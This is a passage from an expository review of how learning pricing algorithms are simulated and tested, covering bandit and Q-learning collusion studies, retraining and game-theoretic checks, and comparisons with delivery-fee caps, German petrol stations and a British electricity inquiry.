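Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner test what happens when sellers use different products in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*. Their sellers use four common bandit algorithms, none of which reacts to rivals' prices:

- Epsilon-greedy usually charges the price with the best record but sometimes picks one at random.

- Thompson sampling draws a plausible profit for each price from its current beliefs and charges the price with the highest draw.

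- Exp3 gradually raises the probability of charging prices that have earned well.

- UCB, short for upper confidence bound, adds a bonus to the average profit of prices it has rarely tried, then charges the price with the highest total.

Bichler and colleagues paired these algorithms with themselves and with each other in five markets with all-or-nothing, linear or logit demand. They ran each pairing ten times in each market, for 250,000 rounds per run. Prices stayed high only when both sellers used UCB, and those prices varied a lot between runs. When UCB faced a different algorithm, prices ended at or only slightly above the equilibrium. The effect also shrank considerably with more than three sellers.

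A likely reason is that two identical UCB sellers tend to test the same prices at the same time. In the logit market with μ = 0.25, each earns 0.337 when both charge 1.90 and 0.234 when both charge 1.50, so the higher price looks better. If only one seller cut its price from 1.90 to 1.65, it would earn 0.403, but sellers that always change prices together never observe that profit. They can observe it if randomness leads them to test different prices, or if one of them faces a rival with a different algorithm.

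Bichler and colleagues also prove that, in symmetric markets with any of the three kinds of demand, sellers end up at or close to the equilibrium price if their algorithms almost never choose a price once its average profit is clearly below another's. The proof gives no limit on how long this takes, and it does not cover the faster version of Exp3 used in most of the experiments.

These findings are good evidence that spurious collusion is fragile when sellers use different software. They are much weaker evidence about genuine collusion, because a bandit that does not see its rival's price cannot learn to punish a price cut. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) notes that other researchers have questioned the robustness of both kinds. Rule tests should therefore mix algorithms within one market, as well as compare markets in which all sellers use the same algorithm.

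### Learning that takes years

Asker and colleagues' patient sellers needed about 4 million rounds to settle when they learned only from the price charged, and 750,000 when they learned from every price. At one price change every 30 seconds, the first would take almost four years and the second almost nine months. Few firms would leave a pricing program unsupervised for that long.

One reply is that newer algorithms learn faster. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) uses soft actor-critic, a neural-network method, in the same stylised market as the 2020 experiment. In some runs, the sellers learned collusive strategies that were best responses to each other, much faster than Q-learners do. The paper also explains why Q-learners take so long. Sellers cannot learn to collude while both are exploring at random, because a rival that sets prices at random cannot threaten punishment.

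Another reply is that firms can train their software before using it. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) argues that an algorithm trained against copies of itself copes well with many kinds of opponent. But Bichler and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn in which collusion broke down when sellers moved from their training market to a different one. Faster learning and advance training make collusion more plausible, but a modeller still has to show that it continues when sellers move to an unfamiliar market.

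### Settled merchants may still be making mistakes

Modellers usually stop a simulation when the merchants' strategies no longer change. Stable strategies show that learning has converged, but not that the merchants have reached a Nash equilibrium. A merchant can estimate profits correctly at the prices it still charges but misjudge them at prices it has stopped trying, and so miss a price that would earn it more.

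A retraining test, like the one Seo and colleagues used on their two sellers, looks for such opportunities:

1. Let all the merchants learn until they settle, then switch off exploration and record each one's profit.

2. Freeze every merchant except one. The frozen merchants still react to prices as they have learned to, but they stop updating their strategies.

3. Retrain the remaining merchant with plenty of exploration, once from its current strategy and once from scratch.

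4. Switch off exploration again and compare the retrained strategy with the old one on fresh seeds. The increase in profit is the merchant's gain from retraining, also called its regret.

5. Repeat this for every merchant, both with and without the rule.

Freezing the rivals makes the problem much easier because the retrained merchant then faces a market that no longer changes. The guarantee for a single Q-learner therefore applies, as long as the merchant sees everything its rivals react to and keeps exploring.

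The test also helps to distinguish genuine from spurious collusion. If the frozen rivals punish price cuts severely enough, the retrained merchant will learn to keep its price high and will gain almost nothing. Otherwise, it will gain by undercutting them. Asker and colleagues' sellers without memory, for example, cannot punish a price cut. Two of them charging 8.34 would each earn 3.17, but a retrained seller could earn 6.24 by cutting its price by 0.10.

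In the 2020 experiment, Calvano and colleagues calculated that sellers could gain only 0.2 percent on average by switching to a best response, which supports the view that the collusion was genuine. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso froze the strategies in their replication and disagreed. They argue that the learned responses deter only a price cut that no profit-maximising seller would choose, and that collusion survives because sellers never try the profitable cuts. The two findings are hard to reconcile, although both studies found high prices. A platform can test a rule without settling this dispute, but it should measure the gain from retraining in its own market.

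Here is an invented example with three merchants.

| | Weekly profit after learning | Weekly profit after retraining | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant A | 500 | 505 | 5 (1%) |
| Merchant B | 420 | 424 | 4 (1%) |
| Merchant C | 300 | 375 | 75 (25%) |

A and B have little to gain from changing strategy, but C has missed a much better one. Suppose the average price was 12.00 without a new rule and 10.60 with it, so the rule seemed to lower prices by 1.40. The modeller gives C its better strategy in both versions and lets all three merchants continue learning. The average price becomes 10.50 without the rule and 10.40 with it, a difference of only 0.10. Almost all of the apparent effect came from the rule prompting C to discover a strategy it could have learned without the rule.

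A small gain is weaker evidence than a large one, so a useful further check is to retrain with a second algorithm or, if the merchants use Q-tables, to calculate the best response exactly. A simulation with a large gain can still be useful, because real merchants also make mistakes, but the modeller needs a reason to believe that they make the same mistakes as the simulated merchants.

### Comparing many strategies

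A retraining test examines one learned outcome, but a market can have several. Modellers can look for them using empirical game-theoretic analysis. They collect strategies from different training runs or algorithms, simulate every combination and record the average profits in a table. The table defines a smaller game, whose equilibria are the combinations that would be stable if merchants could choose only among those strategies.

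In the following invented table, a "patient" merchant always charges a high price, an "undercutter" always charges slightly less than its rival, and a "matcher" charges a high price until its rival cuts, then matches the cut. Each cell gives merchant 1's profit, then merchant 2's.

| | 2 is patient | 2 is an undercutter | 2 is a matcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 is patient | 100, 100 | 60, 120 | 100, 100 |
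| 1 is an undercutter | 120, 60 | 80, 80 | 82, 78 |
| 1 is a matcher | 100, 100 | 78, 82 | 100, 100 |

Two patient merchants are not in equilibrium, because either could earn 120 by undercutting. Two undercutters are in equilibrium, because switching would reduce a merchant's profit from 80 to 78 or less. Two matchers, who earn 100 each, are also in equilibrium. A single training run would show only one of these outcomes, so someone testing a rule could mistake a move between them for the rule's effect. If the modeller had left out the matcher, the table would not have included the high-price equilibrium.

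The Policy Space Response Oracles (PSRO) algorithm adds missing strategies automatically. It finds an equilibrium of the current table, then trains a new strategy for each participant against rivals that play this equilibrium. It adds the new strategies to the table, simulates the new combinations and repeats. If new strategies stop earning more than the old ones, the equilibrium has passed a series of retraining tests.

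Dwarakanath and colleagues compared simultaneous learning with PSRO, a one-at-a-time method, in their simulated economy. Over eight cycles, PSRO needed 800 training episodes to reach rewards similar to those from 4,000 episodes of simultaneous learning. Total regret was lower with PSRO but small with both methods. After simultaneous learning, for example, the government could gain only 0.06 percent by switching to its PSRO strategy.

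The two methods nevertheless led to different economies. The households worked similar hours with simultaneous learning, but with PSRO the less skilled household worked more, and the government collected similar revenue at lower tax rates. Low regret does not guarantee that a simulation has found the only plausible outcome. It also does not rule out a better strategy that neither method produced, since the comparison covered only strategies from these two methods.

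The main drawback of this approach is the number of combinations. Ten different merchants with three strategies each have 59,049 possible combinations. If the merchants are identical, only the number using each strategy matters, which leaves 66. Random variation in the simulated profits can also create false equilibria. To check for this in the two-action game, Conjeaud added small random errors to the profits 1,000 times and recorded how often each equilibrium appeared.

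### A procedure for testing a rule

The following steps check whether a rule's effect depends on the learning method. If the model's market parameters are uncertain, the modeller should repeat the most important steps with several sets of parameter values that fit the data.

1. Separate choosing from judging. Keep fresh runs for the final measurement, as in the tests of learned display rules, and fix the learners' settings before comparing rules. Otherwise it is easy to keep adjusting them until the preferred rule wins.

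2. Use several learning algorithms. Include one that can react to rivals' prices, one that cannot, and one that learns from prices it did not charge. Also test markets in which merchants use different algorithms.

3. Vary the settings over ranges. The most important are exploration, learning rate, patience, memory and starting estimates. Report how often the rule helps across the combinations, as well as its effect at the main setting.

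4. Make the price grid finer, and lengthen the training to match.

5. Start with untrained merchants in some runs and trained ones in others. Include trained merchants that have not met before, and some that learned in a slightly different market.

6. Use enough seeds for the size of the effect. Suppose the rule lowers the price by 0.02 on average, but its effect varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.10. With 10 seeds, the standard error is 0.032, which is larger than the effect. With 100 seeds it is 0.010, and with 1,000 it is 0.003.

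7. Run the retraining test with and without the rule. Compare the gains with the profit changes that the rule causes, and check whether the effect survives when merchants adopt the better strategies.

Banerjee follows several of these steps, comparing 100 training runs with the order book to 100 without it and using the same algorithm, information and permitted price moves in both. With exploration switched off, prices averaged 11.75 percent above the one-round equilibrium in the runs without the order book and 6.23 percent above it in the runs with the order book. The order book closed 47 percent of the gap between the learned and equilibrium prices when the sellers had equal costs and 36 percent when their costs differed.

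Banerjee also tested why prices fell by forcing one seller to cut its price enough to qualify for the order book, starting from the same high prices with and without the order book. The cut made money with the order book but lost money without it because of the rival's later response. This is better evidence than the lower average price alone because it shows that the rule changed the incentive it was designed to change.

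The main tests still rely on one kind of learner, which chooses among six price moves, including the exact cut needed to qualify for the order book. Merchants that choose from a wide range of prices might take longer to discover that cut, so the next test should include them.

### When the ranking of two rules reverses

Suppose a platform wants to compare two rules. Under Rule A, a merchant that cuts its price is the only one on display for a week. Under Rule B, the platform tells each merchant what that merchant would have earned at other prices. The invented figures below show the change in consumer surplus per customer and how much a typical merchant could have gained from retraining before either rule took effect.

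| Learning method | Rule A | Rule B | Gain from retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with memory of past prices | +0.12 | +0.02 | 1% |
| Q-learning without memory, high starting estimates | +0.03 | +0.14 | 35% |
| Thompson sampling | −0.02 | 0.00 | 1% |

Rule A is better if merchants collude by punishing price cuts, because it protects a merchant that cuts its price. Rule B is better if merchants have overlooked profitable cuts. If prices are already competitive, Rule B has no effect and Rule A slightly harms customers by hiding products.

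Averaging the rows can't show which rule is better, because the average depends on how many versions of each learner the modeller happened to include. The average effect is 0.043 for Rule A and 0.053 for Rule B, so Rule B seems better. But if the modeller had tested two similar versions of the learner with memory instead of one, the averages would be about 0.063 for Rule A and 0.045 for Rule B, and Rule A would seem better.

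The platform can report the effect for each kind of learner and explain why the ranking changes. It can also report that Rule B harmed customers in none of these tests, but it cannot conclude that either rule is better in general.

The retraining gains help decide how much weight to give each row. Merchants in the second row could increase their profits by 35 percent. A large retailer with its own analysts would probably notice this, but a small seller using simple software might not. If the platform does not know which kind of merchants it has, it could ask a sample what pricing software they use, or show some of them the information from Rule B and see whether they change their prices.

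## Checking the simulation against real markets

A rule can have the same effect in a simulated market whichever learning method the merchants use, yet not have that effect in a real market, because the simulation leaves out something that matters there. Only a comparison with real data can reveal this, and some comparisons are much more demanding than others.

### Three tests

The easiest test is whether a simulation reproduces patterns the modeller already knows. Uber Eats orders rose by about 50 percent after Atlanta's stay-at-home order in March 2020. Orders on the simulated delivery platform rose by a similar amount during the simulated shock, and Wang and colleagues call this match a basic validation.

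This is weak evidence, because the model was almost certain to produce a rise. After the shock, ordering directly takes so much effort that buyers must use the platform or go without. The size of the rise depends on the platform's starting share of orders. Going from 60 to 90 of every 100 orders is a 50 percent rise, but going from 45 to 90 is a 100 percent rise. The comparison doesn't test whether the starting share was realistic.

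A harder test is to predict data that the modeller did not use for fitting. The demand model built from the British gift shop's records predicted sales that were left out of its fitting data. But those sales took place under the same rules as the sales used for fitting, so a model could predict them well and still be wrong about the effect of a price cut.

The hardest test is to forecast the effect of a rule change before seeing the outcome, because the model must predict behaviour accurately in conditions that nobody has observed.

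| Simulated market | Comparison with real data | Type of test |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery platform | Orders rose about as much as in Atlanta | Known pattern |
| Tokyo stock market | Met four criteria for realistic behaviour, some of them loose | Known patterns |
| Producers who forecast prices | Half the error of the textbook equilibrium, on the experiment used for fitting | Known pattern |
| Three sellers with retail data | Explained 65% of the variation in unseen sales, for the demand model only | Data not used in fitting |
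| Amazon sellers who advertise | Prices were lower where the model predicted, but not clearly higher elsewhere | Data not used in fitting, direction only |
| Nasdaq dealers | Data supported most predictions about penny prices, according to one of the builders | Rule change |

The table omits the logit markets of Calvano and colleagues and of Johnson and colleagues because they do not represent any particular real market.

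### The Lucas critique

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships estimated under one rule may not hold under another, because people change their behaviour when the rule changes. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

Suppose a restaurant sells 100 meals a week through a delivery platform for $30 each. The platform takes a 30 percent commission, or $9, and each meal costs $12 to make. The restaurant keeps $9 per meal, or $900 a week. The city then caps commissions at 15 percent, which raises the profit per meal to $13.50. An analyst who relies on past sales would predict a weekly profit of $1,350.

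But the platform may have promoted the restaurant because it earned $9 on each order. If the platform now promotes other restaurants and sales drop to 80 meals, the restaurant's profit is $1,080. If they drop to 60, it is $810, less than before the cap. The 100 meals a week depended on the old rule as well as on customers' tastes.

Learning merchants partly address this problem because they can work out a new strategy when the rule changes, as the sellers do in the display-rule experiments by Gerstgrasser and colleagues.

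The simulated merchants' learning method, goals, possible actions and competitors stay fixed, while in a real market a rule can change all of these. For example, a firm might give up some profit for a few months to win a prominent place, or low prices might keep new sellers out.

The critique applies even more strongly to the simulated delivery platform, where buyers and restaurants follow the same fixed formulas under every rule.

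### What Uber Eats did in Jersey City

In May 2020, Jersey City limited delivery commissions to 10 percent while restaurant dining rooms were closed. The usual range was 15 to 40 percent, according to Restaurant Business' *Another city caps third party delivery commissions*. Uber Eats responded by adding a $3 customer fee and shrinking its delivery areas. The fee applied only to restaurants in Jersey City, and an Uber spokesman quoted by Hudson County View pointed out that customers could avoid it by ordering from restaurants in surrounding areas.

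| Response | Could the fee simulator produce it? |
|---|---|
| Charge customers more | Yes, but only through a subscription |
| Add the charge only to orders from restaurants under the cap | No, every buyer pays the same subscription |
| Shrink delivery areas | No, a seller's location represents its type of food and its price level |
| Send customers to restaurants in other cities | No, there is only one market |

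A customer who would gain $2 from ordering a meal will not order it if the platform adds a $3 fee to each order, but a subscription she has already paid doesn't affect that decision. The simulator can therefore show customers leaving the platform because of higher charges, but not subscribers ordering less often.

The simulated platform also has no delivery costs, whereas Uber said a 10 percent commission could not cover its costs, including drivers' pay. On a $30 order, cutting the commission from 30 to 10 percent costs the platform $6, and the new fee recovers $3 of that.

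The simulator did get the general response right. It learned to raise its subscription fees when the referral fee was capped, although it had no instruction to pass the cost of a cap on to others. However, Wang and colleagues knew about Jersey City when they wrote their paper, so the simulator reproduced a known pattern rather than predicting the effect of a rule.

### Independent restaurants and chains

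Li and Wang (2024), in *Regulating Powerful Platforms*, compared restaurants in 14 US cities and states that introduced caps between April and July 2020 with restaurants in 54 places that introduced them later. If orders rose by 4 percent in the first group and 6.5 percent in the second over the same weeks, they would estimate that the cap reduced orders by about 2.5 percent. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that orders in both groups would have changed in the same way without the caps.

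Li and Wang used location data from about 35 million phones to count takeaway orders. They counted any visit shorter than 20 minutes as an order, whether the visitor was a customer or a delivery driver. They estimated sales from card payments.

| Effect of a cap | Independent restaurants | Chain restaurants |
|---|---|---|
| Takeaway orders | −2.5% | +4.5% |
| Total sales after commission | −3.9% | +4.5% |

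The caps were intended to help independent restaurants but seem to have helped their larger competitors. Li and Wang say that the caps did not cover chains, so platforms earned more by promoting chains. On one large platform's city pages, the share of independent restaurants fell by 1.3 percentage points after a cap, while the share of restaurants from other cities rose by 3.5 points. The average delivery fee rose by about $0.40.

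The fee simulator could not have predicted this result, because all its sellers pay the same referral fee and, in the cap tests, the platform always recommends the best match. But it has most of the features needed to do so. When Wang and colleagues held fees fixed, they let the platform favour whichever suitable seller brought in the most revenue. If a chain paid 30 percent commission on a $20 meal and an independent restaurant paid 15 percent, the platform would earn $6 from the chain and $3 from the independent, so under that rule it would recommend the chain whenever both were suitable. Rerunning the cap test with two commission rates and learned matching would show whether the simulated platform learns to respond this way.

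The losses that Li and Wang report for independent restaurants may be too large. The restaurants' sales through the platforms fell by an estimated 2.0 percent. If the commission also fell from 30 to 15 percent, the amount they kept from those sales should have risen by about 19 percent, but the estimated rise is only 4.2 percent, so the study may understate what restaurants saved. Takeaway sales after commission fell by only 1.4 percent in a smaller group of restaurants. Much of the 3.9 percent fall in total sales may therefore have come from dining rooms, which the pandemic also affected.

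In *Price Controls in a Multi-Sided Market*, Sullivan (2024) found that customers placed fewer orders through platforms after a cap but ordered more from restaurants directly, which made up for most of the restaurants' lost sales. Li and Wang, by contrast, found that independent restaurants' own takeaway sales fell by 2.9 percent.

The two studies also differ on which restaurants the caps covered. According to Sullivan, only 19 percent of the caps introduced before 2022 exempted chains. Where a cap also covered chains, platforms had less reason to favour them, so Li and Wang's result may not apply to most caps.

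| Effect of a cap | Fee simulator | Li and Wang | Sullivan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charges to customers | Higher subscription | Delivery fee up about $0.40 | Fees up 7–20% |
| Customers' use of platforms | Fewer subscribers | 6.8% fewer transactions | Sales down 7% |
| Restaurants on platforms | Fewer | Not measured | Share up 3.9 percentage points |
| Effect on restaurants | No distinction between chains and independents | Chains gain, independents lose | Restaurants gain overall |

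The simulator correctly predicted the direction of the effects on customers, but it also predicted that restaurants would leave the platform, whereas Sullivan found that more joined. This is probably because the simulated platform could charge restaurants a higher subscription fee. Real delivery platforms mainly charged them a commission on each order, so capping it made joining more attractive.

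Sullivan also built a model of the market in which platforms, restaurants and customers make the best choices available to them without having to learn. Its predictions are close to the measured effects of the caps. This is encouraging, but the data used to fit the model included cities with caps, so the predictions are not forecasts.

In Sullivan's model, a 15 percent cap benefits restaurants but harms platforms and especially customers. The total loss equals 8 percent of what customers and restaurants together gain from the platforms. If restaurants could not change their prices, the effect on customers would be 6.1 times as large and the effect on restaurants 3.8 times as large. The fee simulator holds prices fixed, so it could similarly exaggerate the effects of a cap. But Sullivan's model leaves out recommendations, so it cannot reproduce the response that Li and Wang consider most important.

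### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Field studies can also check whether pricing algorithms raise prices outside simulations. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They found that the software raised profit margins only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it.

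Nobody outside the companies knew which stations used the software, so the researchers had to infer it. Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the team, describe how in an article with the same title. They looked for sudden changes in four kinds of behaviour:

- how often a station changed its prices
- how quickly it reacted to competitors
- how strongly it reacted to the price of crude oil
- how strongly it reacted to the weather

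They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed within four weeks. About 20 percent of stations met this standard, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether a particular station would. They reasoned that a brand's head office may help pay for the software for reasons unrelated to conditions at any one station. If head offices instead supported it where they expected margins to rise, the estimates would be too high.

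Adoption raised margins by about 15 percent on average, and by almost 40 percent in markets with two or three stations where all of them adopted. An earlier version by Assad gave 9 percent on average and 28 percent for pairs of stations that both adopted. Margins rose in both versions, but the size of the increase depended on the details of the analysis.

The pattern supports a main finding of the simulations, that pricing software can weaken competition. If the software only predicted demand better, it should also have raised margins at stations without competitors, and a station should have gained even if its rival did not adopt it. Once every station in a market had adopted the software, the stations were also more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately. This resembles the punishment that Calvano and colleagues describe, but stations that compete normally also respond to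 price cuts.

The study cannot show that the stations learned to collude the way simulated Q-learners do, because the researchers did not observe the algorithms. Several stations may have used software from the same supplier, which could have coordinated their prices. The study also did not test a rule, so it cannot show whether a display rule or an order book would lower the margins.

Even a close match between simulated and real margin increases would mean little. In Johnson and colleagues' market with varied tastes, the learning sellers' margin was 44 percent above the one-round equilibrium margin, similar to the rise of almost 40 percent at the petrol stations. But in their market with close substitutes, the margin was more than seven times the equilibrium margin. The match depends on the value the modeller chose for μ.

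Research on other markets has also linked pricing algorithms to higher prices. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* cites a study by Calder-Wang and Kim that found higher rents and more empty apartments in US buildings that used pricing algorithms. It also cites Musolff's work on software that periodically raises its price to encourage competitors to do the same. A programmer can write such a strategy by hand, so high prices in real markets do not always come from learning.

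### A simulation in a competition inquiry

At least one competition authority has received evidence from a simulation with learning merchants. In 2000, Ofgem, the British energy regulator, wanted electricity generators to accept a licence condition that banned them from abusing their market power. AES and British Energy refused, arguing that they could not significantly influence prices, and the case went to the Competition Commission.

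In *Evaluating individual market power in electricity markets via agent-based simulation*, Bunn and Oliveira (2003) describe the model they used for the inquiry. It had 24 generating companies with 80 generating units between them, and 13 suppliers that bought their electricity. All of them used reinforcement learning to choose prices. The researchers made AES, British Energy or both hold back some of their capacity, and compared the results with runs in which the two companies offered all their capacity.

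Prices on the main market rose significantly in four of the five versions. But the companies' profits rose significantly only when both held back capacity and each also closed a generating unit. This suggested that neither company could profit from raising prices on its own.

There are reasons to be cautious about this result. Bunn and Oliveira conclude that AES could not significantly raise prices alone, but in their own figures, AES alone did raise prices significantly when it closed a generating unit as well as holding back capacity. The main runs also lasted only 50 simulated days. In a longer check, the average price in one busy hour was £24.60 per megawatt-hour after 50 days and £19.80 after 400, so the companies were probably still learning when the main runs ended. Bunn and Oliveira add that their model may overestimate coordination, because real companies must learn while demand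 and fuel costs keep changing.

The Commission rejected the licence condition in a decision Ofgem published in December 2000 (Shuttleworth and Williams, 2001, *UK Competition Commission Rejects Tighter Regulation of Generators*). According to Bunn and Oliveira, it did so mainly because it objected to the principle of such a condition and thought existing competition law was enough. It also accepted that generators with fairly small market shares might sometimes have market power (Oxera, 2018, *Market power in the power market*). The simulation was therefore part of the inquiry but does not seem to have decided the outcome.

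London Business School's *Agent-Based Modelling of Electricity Market Behaviour* says that Ofgem and the National Audit Office also used the school's electricity research in 2000 and 2001. This is the school's own account, and it doesn't say how much any decision depended on the models. In *Agent-based Simulation*, Bunn and Oliveira (2001) had simulated Britain's new electricity trading rules before they took effect. Their predictions could therefore be tested against the real market, but the later paper does not compare the simulated prices with those that followed.

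None of the studies of online marketplaces described earlier reports that a platform or authority used it to make a decision. Like Calvano and colleagues, Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could test firms' pricing algorithms in simulated markets, but Clark and Ershov would have authorities test the algorithms before firms use them. Such a test would not have to predict how a whole market would respond to a new rule.

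### How much evidence a claim needs

A simulation may be good enough to support one claim but not another. The table lists four kinds of claim about a rule or a market, from easiest to hardest to support.

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| An effect is possible | Sellers can learn high prices without communicating | One simulation in which the modeller has checked how the effect arises |
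| The effect has a certain direction | A commission cap raises customers' fees | The same direction with different learners and market settings, and no likely response left out that could reverse it |
| One rule is better than another | Capping every charge protects sellers better than capping one | Tests of both rules in the same markets, including responses that would affect one rule more than the other |
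| The effect has a certain size | A cap reduces platform sales by 7% | A model fitted to the market that has correctly predicted the effect of a similar rule change |

Even without real data, a simulation can show that an effect is possible. Calvano and colleagues' experiment shows that Q-learners can reach high prices without communicating, which would be true even if no firm used Q-learning. But the experiment cannot show how often this happens in real markets.

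A simulation can get the direction of a rule's effect wrong because it leaves out a single response. In the restaurant example, the cap raised profits if the platform kept recommending the restaurant, but lowered them if the platform changed its recommendations and sales fell to 60 meals. More training would not reveal this in a model whose platform could not change its recommendations. Field evidence on a similar rule is especially useful here because it includes responses the modeller did not think of.

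Comparing two rules can be easier than predicting the size of either effect, because errors that affect both predictions equally cancel out. Suppose a simulation predicts that Rule A will benefit each customer by $3 and Rule B by $2. If both predictions are $1.50 too high, Rule A is still better. But if sellers find a way around only Rule A, cutting its benefit to $1.50, Rule B is better.

In Wang and colleagues' simulation, more sellers survived when all the platform's charges were capped. Sullivan found that capping both commissions and customers' fees can increase total welfare but may harm restaurants. Lower fees encourage customers to switch from direct orders, on which restaurants pay no commission, to the platform. This switch matters less during a lockdown, when few people can order directly. The better rule for restaurants may therefore depend on whether there is a lockdown.

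The delivery caps offer a good test of claims about size. According to Sullivan, 78 percent of the caps introduced before 2022 limited commissions to 15 percent, while others set limits between 10 and 20 percent. A modeller could fit a simulator to data from before the caps and from cities with a 15 percent cap, then publish predictions for cities with a 10 percent cap before looking at their results.

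The simulator should also have to beat a simple forecast. If a cut in commission from 30 to 15 percent reduces platform sales by 7 percent, one could assume that a cut from 30 to 10 percent, which is a third larger, would reduce them by about 9.3 percent. If the simulator's predictions were no closer to the actual change than this forecast, a regulator could estimate the size of the effect just as well without it.
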